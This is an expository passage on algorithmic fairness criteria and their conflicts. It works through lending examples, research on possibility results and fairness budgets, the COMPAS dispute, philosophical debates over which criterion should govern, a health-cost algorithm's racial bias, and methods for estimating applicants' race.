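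Bell and colleagues tested 32 combinations of a prediction task and a way of grouping people, using datasets on school exams, loans, diabetes and US census surveys. For each combination, a solver searched for a list of people to select, 30% of them wrongly, that made error rates and predictive values nearly equal across groups. It found one for at least some list lengths in 29 of the 32 combinations. They conclude that a margin of 5 percentage points was workable when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and in some cases 20. Base rates near one half made such lists easier to find. The solver found lists for a task about travel times, where base rates by race ranged from 49% to 69%, but none for a German exam where the rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones.

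These results show only what is possible when everyone's true outcome is known. The solver used those outcomes to choose people, whereas a lender has to rely on information such as income and debts. Bell and colleagues argue that wherever such a list exists, some model would select it, but the model they offer as proof just looks up each person's place in the dataset. They leave open how to find a usable model.

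The lender's 20-point difference in base rates is at the edge of their range. If the lender used the full 5-point margin on both error rates, it could approve 77.5% of good and 22.5% of bad borrowers in A, and 82.5% of good and 17.5% of bad borrowers in B. The gap in predictive value would shrink from 13 points to 8, which is still outside the margin, and even this would require a better model for B. Greater accuracy in both groups would help more. A model that approved 90% of good and 5% of bad borrowers in each group would have predictive values of 96% and 92%, within the margin and with no gap in error rates. However, its impact ratio would be 0.70, because more accurate decisions bring selection rates closer to the base rates.

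The choice of metrics also affects how hard it is to satisfy them all at once. Bell and colleagues derive a formula for the case where overall accuracy replaces predictive value. If every gap must be within γ and the base rates differ by d, the share of all possible combinations of error rates that qualifies is 4γ/d − 4γ²/d². For a 5-point margin and a 20-point difference, that is 75%. The lender, which is right about 80% of people in each group, meets all three criteria exactly. A vendor could therefore announce that its product satisfies three fairness criteria at once without addressing the conflict between error rates and predictive value.

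### Calibrated scores, equal errors in the decisions

Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, avoid the impossibility theorems by applying each criterion at a different stage. They require the score to be calibrated, and they require error rates to be equal across groups when a lender turns the score into a decision by applying one cut-off to everyone.

They show that this works under one condition. In each group, the share of approved applicants who would repay must be at least as high as the cut-off, and the share of refused applicants who would repay must be below it. The lender meets this condition for any cut-off between 27.3% and 72.7%. Applying a 50% cut-off to the four calibrated scores described earlier (85.7% and 27.3% in A, 72.7% and 14.3% in B) reproduces the lender's existing decisions, which already have equal error rates.

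The lender's costs determine where the cut-off should be. If a bad loan costs ten times as much as a missed good one, the lender should approve only applicants whose chance of repaying is above 10/11, or about 91%. Approved applicants in both groups repay less often than that, so the condition fails, and the lender would need a more informative model.

Reich and Vijaykumar tested a version that equalises only true positive rates, using a US household survey with more than 1,800 variables. They predicted whether people would pay their rent, mortgage and utilities, and compared people with and without education beyond secondary school. Under the most accurate scores, a lender would approve 79.5% of the more educated people who paid these bills and 66.1% of the less educated people who did. Their adjusted scores gave 72.7% for both groups and raised the lender's loss by about 3%. Removing sensitive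 variables from the data, which many firms do instead, raised the loss by 14% and lowered the approval rates to 60.3% and 51.8%.

So a decision-maker can have calibrated scores and equal error rates, which many readers of the original theorems thought impossible. But the adjustment makes scores less precise, partly by randomising them, and it handles each group separately, so group membership affects the score even though the cut-off is the same for everyone. Predictive parity still fails, since approved applicants in the running example have an 86% chance of repaying in A and a 73% chance in B.

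### When people respond to the rule

Base rates can change if people adjust their behaviour to how an organisation judges them. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, model people who decide whether to comply with a requirement, such as a tax rule. Complying has a cost that varies from person to person, and it raises the chance of a favourable decision from the false positive rate to the true positive rate. A person complies if the cost is less than that increase multiplied by the value of a favourable decision.

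Penn and Patty prove that if the stakes may differ between groups, an institution in this model can always equalise the error rates first and then adjust each group's stakes until the base rates match. Equalised odds and predictive parity then no longer conflict.

In one of their examples, the costs of compliance follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in group A and on 1 in group B. If the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by 60 points, as it does for the lender, and the stakes are 1 for everybody, 73% of A and 34% of B comply. To bring B up to 73%, the institution has to raise the stakes for B to 2.67, which makes the same favourable decision worth more than two and a half times as much to B's members as to A's. A lender might do this by offering B's successful applicants much cheaper loans, and A's applicants could object that this was unfair to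 them.

Equal stakes can be enough, but never when one group faces higher costs throughout, which is how Penn and Patty represent structural disadvantage. Their argument doesn't apply to facts that people can't change in response to the rule, such as a medical diagnosis or a criminal record.

### A budget for the gaps

The original theorems establish that some gap must remain, but not how large it is. Elzayn and Goldin (2026) calculate the total for any yes-or-no decision in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*. They add up the gaps in predictive value, wrongful rejection, true positive rate and false positive rate, each with a weight that depends mainly on how many people from both groups it covers. They prove that the sum equals a "total unfairness budget", which is the model's mean squared error multiplied by the difference between one group's share of the actual positives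 and its share of the actual negatives.

Across both groups, 80% of the people the lender approves would repay, as would 20% of those it refuses. Predicting those rates for everyone gives a mean squared error of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Group A makes up 60% of the people who would repay and 40% of those who would not, a difference of 0.2, so the budget is 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.032. The error rates are equal, so they contribute nothing. The gaps in predictive value and wrongful rejection are 13 percentage points each, with a weight of 0.123, so each contributes 0.016.

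If the lender adjusts its decisions without making them more accurate by this measure, it can only move the 0.032 from one gap to another. The more accurate model above, which approves 90% of good and 5% of bad borrowers, would cut the total to 0.014. Elzayn and Goldin also tested bias-reduction methods from Fairlearn and AIF360 on standard datasets. Methods that narrowed one gap tended to widen another and increase the total, because they made the model less accurate.

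The budget limits only the net total. Gaps in opposite directions cancel, as they do in AIF360's average of error-rate gaps, so an individual gap can be much larger than the budget suggests. The sum also excludes selection rates, so a perfect model would have a budget of zero and still approve 60% of one group and 40% of the other.

Elzayn and Goldin also found that the conflict need not arise when the outcome is an amount. Suppose a lender predicts what share of a loan each borrower will repay, and shares are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The lender knows only whether each borrower will repay more than half, so it predicts 75% for those who will and 25% for the rest. Group A makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower half, but within each half, the share repaid does not depend on group. People with the same prediction then repay the same share on average in both groups, and people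 who repay the same share receive the same prediction. Both kinds of fairness hold even though the predictions are imperfect and group A repays more. The example is artificial, and the conflict returns under conditions that many real models may meet, for instance when the proportion of people who belong to one group rises steadily with the outcome and predictions vary less than outcomes.

### No finite checklist is a guarantee

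Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that meeting every criterion on a finite list, however long and compatible, can't certify a model as fair in their sense. They treat a criterion as a comparison between two groups' averages of some quantity calculated from people's data. If the groups' data differ in any way, some quantity has different averages, and a finite list can always miss it. For example, two groups might have the same average income and the same spread of incomes, but differ in how many people have no income. The theorem holds even when base rates are equal.

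This strict notion of fairness counts any difference between the groups' data as a potential violation, including differences that no decision uses and that harm nobody. The theorem is a good reason to distrust a certificate for passing all tests, but it doesn't show that anything is wrong with the certified model. Checklists also differ in quality. When Matsui Smola and Smola chose the most informative criteria for the COMPAS data, the difference remaining after two of them was too small to measure.

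Their more useful result for organisations quantifies the conflict between selection rates and error rates. The gap in selection rates plus the larger of the two error-rate gaps must be at least the difference in base rates multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates in either group. The lender is already at this limit, since 12 + 0 = 20 × 0.6. If a regulator required the gaps between the groups in selection rates and both error rates to be at most 2 points, the lender's true positive rate could exceed its false positive rate by at most 20 points, compared with 60 now. It might, for example, approve about 60% of good borrowers and 40% of bad ones.

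### Making decisions mean the same thing

Calibrated scores mean the same thing in every group, but decisions based on them usually don't, because predictive value is an average over everyone above the cut-off, and that average can differ between groups. In *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, Benger and Ligett (2026) show how to make decisions mean the same thing in every group while losing as little accuracy as possible. Their criterion, sufficiency, is stricter than the predictive parity discussed so far. It requires approved applicants to be equally likely to repay whatever their group, and the same must hold among refused applicants. Their method finds the combinations of these two repayment rates that every group can reach, then picks the most accurate. It usually requires a different rule for each group and some decisions by lottery.

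If the lender had no information beyond its present approvals and refusals, the best it could do would be a repayment rate, in both groups, of 72.7% among approved applicants and 27.3% among refused ones. To achieve this, it would randomly choose 160 of A's refused applicants to approve and 160 of B's approved applicants to refuse. It would then approve 72% of A and 28% of B, an impact ratio of 0.39. It would approve 87% of A's good borrowers and 51% of B's, and its decisions would be correct for 73% of applicants, down from 80%.

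The loss of accuracy is much smaller with finer scores. Benger and Ligett applied the method to FICO scores, which US lenders use to judge creditworthiness. Under the most accurate rule, 91% of approved white applicants and 79% of approved Black applicants would repay, as would 20% of refused white applicants and 13% of refused Black applicants. Under the adjusted rule, 91% of approved applicants and 23% of refused applicants in each group would repay, and accuracy fell only from 88.2% to 86.8%. However, those rates imply that the approval rate for Black applicants fell by about 15 percentage points. The adjusted rule for white applicants was also partly random, so two white applicants with the same score could receive different decisions.

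Equalised odds still fails under this method, as it must under the original theorems. Benger and Ligett can search for the sufficient rule that violates equalised odds least, and in their tests that rule was often nearly as accurate as the best one. Their method also depends on scores that are well calibrated in each group. With more than two groups, fewer combinations are achievable for every group, and sometimes none are.

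## Arguments over which criterion should govern

Since the criteria conflict, an organisation has to decide which gaps matter most. Much of the debate over this choice grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending.

### COMPAS and its two sets of figures

In 2016 the US news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, where courts used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that reporters obtained the scores through a public records request and matched them to court and jail records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and any score above 4 out of 10 as a prediction of reoffending. A false positive is therefore someone whom COMPAS marked as higher risk but who did not reoffend.

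| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (reoffenders marked low risk) | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased, because Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to be scored as higher risk. Northpointe, which developed it, replied that the score was about equally reliable for both groups. Of the defendants scored as higher risk, 63% of the Black ones and 59% of the white ones reoffended.

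Both sets of figures are right. ProPublica divided the false positives by everyone who did not reoffend, while Northpointe's measure divides them by everyone COMPAS marked as higher risk. Because the base rates of reoffending differed, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, a tool with such similar predictive values for the two groups could not also have had equal error rates. ProPublica replied to Northpointe that judges, who are the product's customers, want to know how far to trust a score, while defendants who would not reoffend want to know how likely the tool is to mark them as dangerous.

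*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a mistake in how ProPublica built its dataset that raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the predictive values but has little effect on the error rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands.

### The burden of mistakes

The case for looking at error rates rests on how decisions affect people. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that predictive value bears on what a judge should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness mostly concerns how to treat people. The same belief can justify different actions. Airport staff search passengers on slight suspicion because a search is a minor intrusion and a missed terrorist could kill. Courts convict only when they are nearly certain because punishing an innocent person is a serious wrong. The jurist William Blackstone expressed the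 courts' attitude as a ratio of errors, writing that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer.

Hellman would therefore compare the groups' ratios of false positive rate to false negative rate. For COMPAS, the ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants (45 ÷ 28) and 0.5 for white defendants (23 ÷ 48). It looks as if someone had decided that jailing a harmless person matters less when the person is Black. A court that convicted Black defendants on the balance of probabilities and white defendants only beyond reasonable doubt would clearly be discriminating, and Hellman thinks that applying different error ratios would be discrimination too.

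But she also warns that the ratio depends on who enters the pool. If police arrested the first 100 people they met, a fair court would release far more of them than Blackstone's ratio suggests. She therefore treats unequal ratios as a sign that something may be wrong, such as biased data or a tool that compounds an earlier injustice. This is a much weaker position than requiring equal error rates. Her preferred remedy is a more accurate model, even if it has to use race to decide which other facts are relevant. Unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending among white defendants but not Black ones.

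### One standard, unequal error rates

A single lending standard can produce unequal error rates as well as unequal default rates. Suppose another lender knows each applicant's exact chance of repaying and approves everyone whose chance is at least 50%. It has 100 applicants from each of two groups, C and D.

| Chance of repaying | Decision | C: applicants | C: would repay | D: applicants | D: would repay |
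|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Approve | 60 | 54 | 20 | 18 |
| 60% | Approve | 20 | 12 | 20 | 12 |
| 10% | Refuse | 20 | 2 | 60 | 6 |

The lender refuses 2 of the 68 people in C who would repay (3%) and 6 of the 36 in D (17%), even though any two applicants with the same chance of repaying get the same decision. To lower D's rate to C's, the lender would have to approve about 49 of the 60 applicants in D who are least likely to repay, and about 44 of those 49 would default. To raise C's rate to D's, it would have to refuse about 16 of the C applicants with a 60% chance of repaying while approving everyone in D with the same chance.

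Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality, because error rates include people far from the margin, the point at which the lender switches from refusal to approval. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that legal and economic ideas of fairness usually concern decisions at the margin. They recommend estimating risk as accurately as possible, then applying one cut-off that reflects the costs of a decision. For instance, if society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, judges should detain anyone whose risk of committing one is above 25%.

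False positive rates can also improve for bad reasons. Suppose the Broward police had arrested another 1,000 Black people for minor offences, and all of them had received low scores and had not reoffended. The false positive rate for Black defendants would have fallen from 45% to 29% (805 ÷ 2,795), although COMPAS would still have wrongly marked the same 805 people as higher risk.

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. He imagines a teacher grading two sections of a course. In the first, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In the second, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in the first section and 20 in the second, and 80% of the Bs in each section are correct. The teacher therefore wrongly gives a B to 2 of the 20 papers that deserve an A in the first section, a false positive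 rate of 10%, and to 4 of the 10 in the second, a rate of 40%. A student in the second section who wrongly got a B can complain. But Long says the student has no reason to wish to have been in the first section, because the teacher would have graded the paper the same way there. Long concludes that a procedure isn't unfair to a group if nobody in it has a reason to prefer being in the other group.

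The example depends on the same paper getting the same grade in either section, which the numbers don't guarantee. The teacher's As are correct 90% of the time in the first section (18 of 20) but only 60% in the second (6 of 10). The second section's good papers may have been harder to recognise, or the teacher may have read them carelessly. The error rates alone don't show which, so a gap between them is worth investigating even if Long is right about what makes a procedure unfair.

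Long's other argument is harder to answer. Suppose a city used COMPAS to give cash to people at high risk of rearrest. To equalise false positive rates, the city would have to set a higher cut-off for Black defendants. Long thinks equal rates seem right for detention only because the group with the higher base rate also happens to be disadvantaged. He accepts that errors can be worse for some groups, for instance when detaining many harmless people damages a whole community. In that case, he would raise the cut-off for that group because of the greater harm, whatever the base rates.

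### Coins, rooms and calibration

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that calibration within groups is the only common statistical criterion that fairness might require. In his example, each person gets a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses that chance as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. The algorithm ignores the rooms, and nobody could predict better. The table shows the results when the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

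| | First room | Second room |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm in Hedden's example is obviously fair, but it fails every criterion he considers except calibration, even though the base rates are equal. One such example is enough to show that a criterion isn't necessary for fairness, but it doesn't show that failing the criterion is irrelevant in practice. Hedden accepts that failures can be evidence of unfairness. He also accepts that the rooms he uses as groups differ from races or sexes, which have histories of oppression and affect the traits a model uses.

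Hedden's critics, in a reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, accept that the criteria are not necessary for every system. They argue, however, that his reasoning doesn't apply to most of the automated systems now in use, and that the criteria might be necessary for some of these. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, questions calibration, since people do not normally think that hiring is unfairly biased just because it isn't calibrated. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a weaker requirement called "spanning". Every calibrated score meets this requirement, which, unlike calibration, is compatible with equalised odds outside trivial cases.

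Calibration also offers little protection against deliberate discrimination. Suppose the lender with groups C and D ignored everything about D's applicants except their postcode and gave them all a score of 36%. The score would be calibrated, because 36 of the 100 would repay. The lender would refuse all of them, including the 20 with a 90% chance of repaying. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this tactic to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods. Hedden agrees that calibration probably isn't sufficient for fairness.

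A score can be calibrated for one set of groups but not for another. COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race in Broward County, but Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women who scored 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. A judge who treated equal scores alike would have held women to a stricter standard. Fixing this requires the score to take sex into account, as the score used in Wisconsin does.

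### Demographic parity when the labels are doubtful

Error rates, predictive values and calibration all depend on outcome labels. COMPAS is supposed to predict crime, but ProPublica could check it only against arrests. Suppose 300 people reoffend in each of two groups of 1,000, and police catch half of the offenders in one group and a third in the other. The records will show 150 reoffenders in the first group and 100 in the second. A model that predicted these arrests perfectly would mark 15% of the first group and 10% of the second as dangerous, and it would pass every test that used the same records. A test for demographic parity would reveal the disparity because it compares selection rates, which don't depend on outcome labels.

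A similar argument applies to lending. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) models a lender whose scores systematically understate one group's creditworthiness. Such a lender makes too few loans to the group, so a rule that pushes it to lend more helps in more cases than it would if the scores were accurate.

The other argument for demographic parity is that it can help redress past discrimination. If that discrimination left one group with less wealth, lenders using accurate scores will keep directing credit to the other group. Corbett-Davies and Goel criticize parity rules but accept that different lending standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run.

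Equal selection rates are right only under particular assumptions, which weakens both arguments. In the arrest example, parity gives the right answer because the true rates are equal. If they were 30% and 20%, parity would overcorrect. A lender pursuing redress also has to consider that a borrower who defaults faces fees and a damaged credit record, so extra loans can harm the people they were meant to help. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, call the four-fifths rule a crude test that often flags hiring practices that don't need scrutiny and misses others that do. For example, it can flag a necessary test that men and women pass at different rates and miss a pointless one that they pass equally often.

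### Individual and counterfactual fairness

Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, requires a model to treat similar people similarly. Two people's chances of approval may differ by no more than the distance between them on an agreed scale of similarity. If two applicants are 0.05 apart, their chances may differ by at most 5 percentage points. An ordinary cut-off of 600 can break this rule, since an applicant who scores 601 gets the loan and one who scores 599 doesn't. To follow the rule, the lender would have to use a lottery for scores near the cut-off.

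It is hard to agree on how to measure similarity. Someone has to decide whether an applicant who took three years off work to raise children is similar to one who never stopped working, and people who argue over fairness disagree about this kind of question. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that the original proposal doesn't specify a measure. A lender could define similar people as those with the same risk of default, but it would then be using a common standard based on recorded outcomes again, with the same doubts about the labels. Hellman thinks the approach can capture the idea that each person deserves rational treatment, but not the concern that members of different groups deserve treatment as equals.

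Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues introduced in 2017, requires that a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group. To test this, an analyst has to change the entry for race or sex in the person's file and also anything that group membership affected, such as schooling or pay. This requires a causal model of how group membership affects the other inputs.

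Suppose the lender's score rises by 2 points for every $1,000 of income, the cut-off is 600, and a woman scores 595. If one analyst estimates that sex discrimination reduced her pay by $4,000, her counterfactual score is 603, and the refusal was unfair by this criterion. If another estimates the loss at $1,000, her score is 597, and she would still have been refused. Nobody can observe what she would have earned as a man, and different causal models can fit the same data equally well. An organisation that reports counterfactual fairness therefore needs to publish its causal assumptions. Even so, this criterion comes closest to addressing what a refused applicant usually asks, which is whether they would have been accepted if they had belonged to a different group.

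### Objections to the institution's goal

Using any of the criteria so far means accepting the institution's goal. A court that checks whether COMPAS makes equal errors by race has already accepted that it may jail people for crimes they might commit later. A benefits agency could falsely accuse people of fraud at the same rate in every group and still treat every group badly.

Hellman distinguishes comparative from non-comparative fairness. A comparative complaint is that a person was treated worse than someone else, and fairness metrics measure this. A non-comparative complaint is that a person was treated worse than anyone ought to be. In Broward County, COMPAS marked as higher risk 1,282 people of all races who did not reoffend, and a judge who jailed one of them could not justify it by pointing out that the errors were evenly spread. Long, who defends calibration, thinks the fairest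 choice is often to abolish a procedure, and that this is probably true of most pretrial detention.

The problem may also lie outside the model. Hedden compares fair prediction to congestion charges, which burden poor drivers more. A city could exempt poor drivers from the charge, but he thinks it would be better to keep the charge and cut their income tax. Likewise, if group B repays less often because its members earn less, changing the lender's cut-off would not raise their wages.

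Measurement is still needed even if these objections are right. If a county abandons its risk score, judges will still decide whom to detain, and their decisions will have error rates. Without figures from before and after the change, nobody could tell whether defendants were better off. ProPublica's tables also gave critics of the whole practice much of their evidence. But the objections do show that a good result on a fairness metric is not a reason to use a model.

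### Levelling down

An organisation can close a gap by treating the better-off group worse. The original lender could equalise its selection rates by refusing another 120 people from group A, without approving anyone else in group B. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is easiest to criticise when nobody benefits. But if an employer has a fixed number of jobs, turning down one applicant makes room for another.

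A parity rule can harm both groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel used the Broward data to estimate the risk of violent crime and assumed that the best cut-off for detention was 25%. The best way to equalise false positive rates was then to use cut-offs of 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (The paper prints these the other way round, which contradicts its conclusion.) Courts would detain some white defendants whose risk was too low to justify it and release some high-risk Black defendants, whose likely victims live mostly in Black communities. This argument depends on the risk estimates being accurate and on detention preventing the crimes.

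Making predictions worse can also close a gap. Corbett-Davies and Goel gradually blurred the scores of Black defendants by averaging low-risk and high-risk people together. The false positive rates became equal only when the scores barely distinguished defendants who would reoffend from those who would not. Given one Black defendant of each kind, the scores ranked the one who would reoffend as riskier 57% of the time, down from 76%. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) reports a similar failure on artificial data, where a rule meant to equalise the share of positive predictions that were wrong increased that share in both groups.

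More recent evidence suggests that enforced parity helps most when the initial gap is large. Narla tested models from seven data sources, including criminal justice, lending, education and healthcare, using a Fairlearn tool that sets a separate cut-off for each group. When the gap in selection rates was above 20 percentage points, requiring demographic parity reduced it for 9 of 14 models, or 13 of 14 after Narla excluded groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data. When the initial gap was below 5 points, requiring parity increased it for 3 of 4 models. All four came from two lending datasets in which the groups were income bands or types of business, so this is weak evidence about race or sex.

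The results behind these averages varied widely. In data on law students, the rule raised the ratio of minority to majority predicted pass rates on the bar exam from 0.64 to 0.96 for one model. In loan data from LendingClub, a model had predicted default for the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as for the richest quarter. The rule brought that ratio to 0.97 but raised predicted defaults from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, when only 20% of borrowers actually defaulted. A lender that acted on these predictions would refuse far more people at every income level. The parity rule may not be the whole cause, because the tool also changed how it weighed the two kinds of error, and Narla did not test that change separately. Still, checking only the ratio would miss the increase, so an organisation that enforces parity should also compare each group's rates before and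 after.

### Matching the criterion to the cost of errors

None of these arguments establishes one criterion for every use. A practical approach is to ask what harm each kind of mistake causes and who suffers it, then choose the criterion that tracks the most serious harm.

| Use | Cost of a wrongly favourable decision | Cost of a wrongly unfavourable decision |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | The lender loses money and the borrower's credit suffers | A creditworthy person goes without a loan |
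| Hiring | The employer gets a poor worker | A capable person loses a job |
| Policing | Someone becomes a victim of a preventable crime | Police search or jail a harmless person |
| Medical triage | A patient who could wait takes up a doctor's time | A seriously ill patient waits too long |

In lending, approving more people isn't always kinder, because applicants are hurt both when they are refused loans they would have repaid and when they are given loans they can't repay. Calibration within groups is the best starting point, especially for scores near the cut-off. If group B's weakest approved borrowers repay more often than group A's, the lender is probably holding B to a higher standard. The true positive rate measures how often the lender approves people who would repay, but it can only be estimated without outcomes for refused applicants. Since a score can be calibrated and still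 produce redlining, the lender should also check that it hasn't left out information that would distinguish good borrowers in one group.

Employers have no outcomes for rejected applicants, and for the people they hire the usual record is a manager's opinion, which may be biased. If employers could measure the true positive rate, it would reflect the harm to capable applicants. In practice, selection rates among people who meet the job's real requirements are more useful. A gap between groups should prompt the questions a court would ask in a disparate-impact case, but it should not automatically lead to a quota.

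In policing, the worst harm to the people being judged falls on those who have done nothing wrong, so the false positive rate matters most. Police should calculate it among all the harmless people they could have stopped or searched. If they count only people they arrested, extra arrests of harmless people can make the rate look better. A gap between groups doesn't prove that officers applied different standards, for the reasons Corbett-Davies and Goel give, but it does show which group bears more of the burden. Calibration is a weaker safeguard here because the records of who committed a crime depend partly on where police looked.

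In triage, the main danger is missing someone who is seriously ill. The criterion that addresses this is an equal true positive rate, which means the model prioritizes the same share of seriously ill patients in every group. The scores should also be calibrated within groups, because doctors have to rank patients against each other. Demographic parity is a poor fit because some groups, such as older patients, are more often seriously ill. Equal true positive rates and calibration both depend on accurate records of illness. They would give false reassurance if the hospital measured need by past spending on care, as one widely used health algorithm did.

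## Choosing the outcome, the groups and the level of analysis

The lender approves 80% of good borrowers in both groups, but that figure depends on who counts as a good borrower. Suppose the lender counts only people who would miss no payments in two years. Of the 600 people in B this rule counts as bad borrowers, 100 would pay late and then settle the whole debt. The lender approves 20% of them, the same rate as for other bad borrowers. If it counted these late payers as good, B would have 500 good borrowers, of whom the lender approves 340, or 68%. If group A has no such late payers, a 12-point gap in true positive rates would appear without any change to the model or its decisions.

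Before applying any formula, an analyst chooses which outcome to measure, how to sort people into groups, and which decisions to count together, and any of these choices can reverse a finding.

### A health algorithm that predicted costs

US health systems run programmes that give extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs. Many use commercial risk scores to choose the patients, and by industry estimates these scores cover about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used score in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if they scored in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider others above the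 55th percentile.

The algorithm did not use race. It used a year of insurance claims to predict the cost of each patient's care the following year. Its scores were close to calibrated for cost but far from calibrated for illness. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. At the 97th percentile, where automatic selection began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

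Both findings are correct, because the US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. For the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost about $1,800 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, discrimination and lower trust in doctors. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicts cost accurately will understate how ill Black patients are.

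Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no one can know in advance, so a new model would achieve less. Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three models on the same inputs to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted total costs, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs (from emergencies and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model would be less useful to a hospital that mainly wants to save money, because the patients it ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for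 the total-cost model.

Human review corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if patients had been picked at random from each score band, at the rate the hospital enrolled patients from that band, and 26.9% if the patients with the worst predicted health in each band had been picked.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it tried predicting a mixture of health and cost instead, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

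Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, attribute the entire rise to 46.5% to the replacement of cost with a closer measure of need, which overstates the effect of retraining the models. But they are right in their main point, that an audit that begins after an organisation has chosen its objective can certify an unequal policy. They therefore want auditors to ask who chose the objective, what alternatives the organisation considered and why the recorded outcome is a fair stand-in for the real goal.

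An organisation can test this only if it records a second outcome. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) presents a method that identified the least biased of the same three outcomes using data on just 1,024 patients. The hospital could compare outcomes because it had diagnoses and laboratory results as well as bills, but a lender that records only missed payments could not.

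### Asking people which group they belong to

The most direct way to learn someone's race, disability or religion is to ask them. Analysts usually judge other methods against self-report, since these traits are partly a matter of how people see themselves. Analysts must still decide how to group the answers. In the hospital study, the Black group included everyone who identified as Black, even if they also gave another race. Putting those people in a separate mixed category would have made the Black group smaller and might have changed the results.

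Many people leave the question blank, and they may differ from those who answer. Suppose half of the original lender's applicants in each group leave it blank. In group A, the lender approves 56% of applicants whether they answer or not. In group B, it approves 50% of those who answer and 38% of those who don't. The true approval rates are still 56% and 44%, but the lender can calculate group B's rate only from applicants who answered, so it reports an impact ratio of 0.89 instead of 0.786.

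The lender can't calculate the 38%, because it doesn't know which of the people who didn't answer belong to B. But it can see that it approves 53% of all the people who answered and 47% of those who didn't. That difference is a reason to distrust the 0.89, and a lender can check for it using records it already has.

### Estimating race from surname and address

When nobody has asked, US analysts often estimate race with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. For each person, the software:

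1. looks up the surname in a census table, which gives the share of people with that name who belong to each racial group;
2. finds the small census area that contains the address, and looks up what fraction of each group's national population lives there;
3. multiplies the two numbers for each group, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

Suppose 30% of people with an applicant's surname belong to B and 70% to A. Of every 100,000 members of each group, 4 members of B and 1 member of A live in the applicant's neighbourhood. Multiplying these figures gives 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for B and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for A, so the chance that the applicant belongs to B is 1.2 ÷ 1.9, or 63%. The analyst can then count this person as 63% of a member of B, or assign people to a group only when the probability exceeds a threshold, such as 80%. The second option is simpler, but it drops or mislabels many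 people with common names in mixed neighbourhoods.

The method works best for groups with distinctive surnames, such as Hispanic and many Asian Americans. Black and White Americans share many surnames, so the estimate for them depends heavily on the address and is weak where the two groups live side by side. The method does poorly for Native Americans and people of mixed race, and can misclassify anyone who took a spouse's surname. Rare surnames are missing from the census table. The formula also assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within a racial group, which is false where families from one country settle together.

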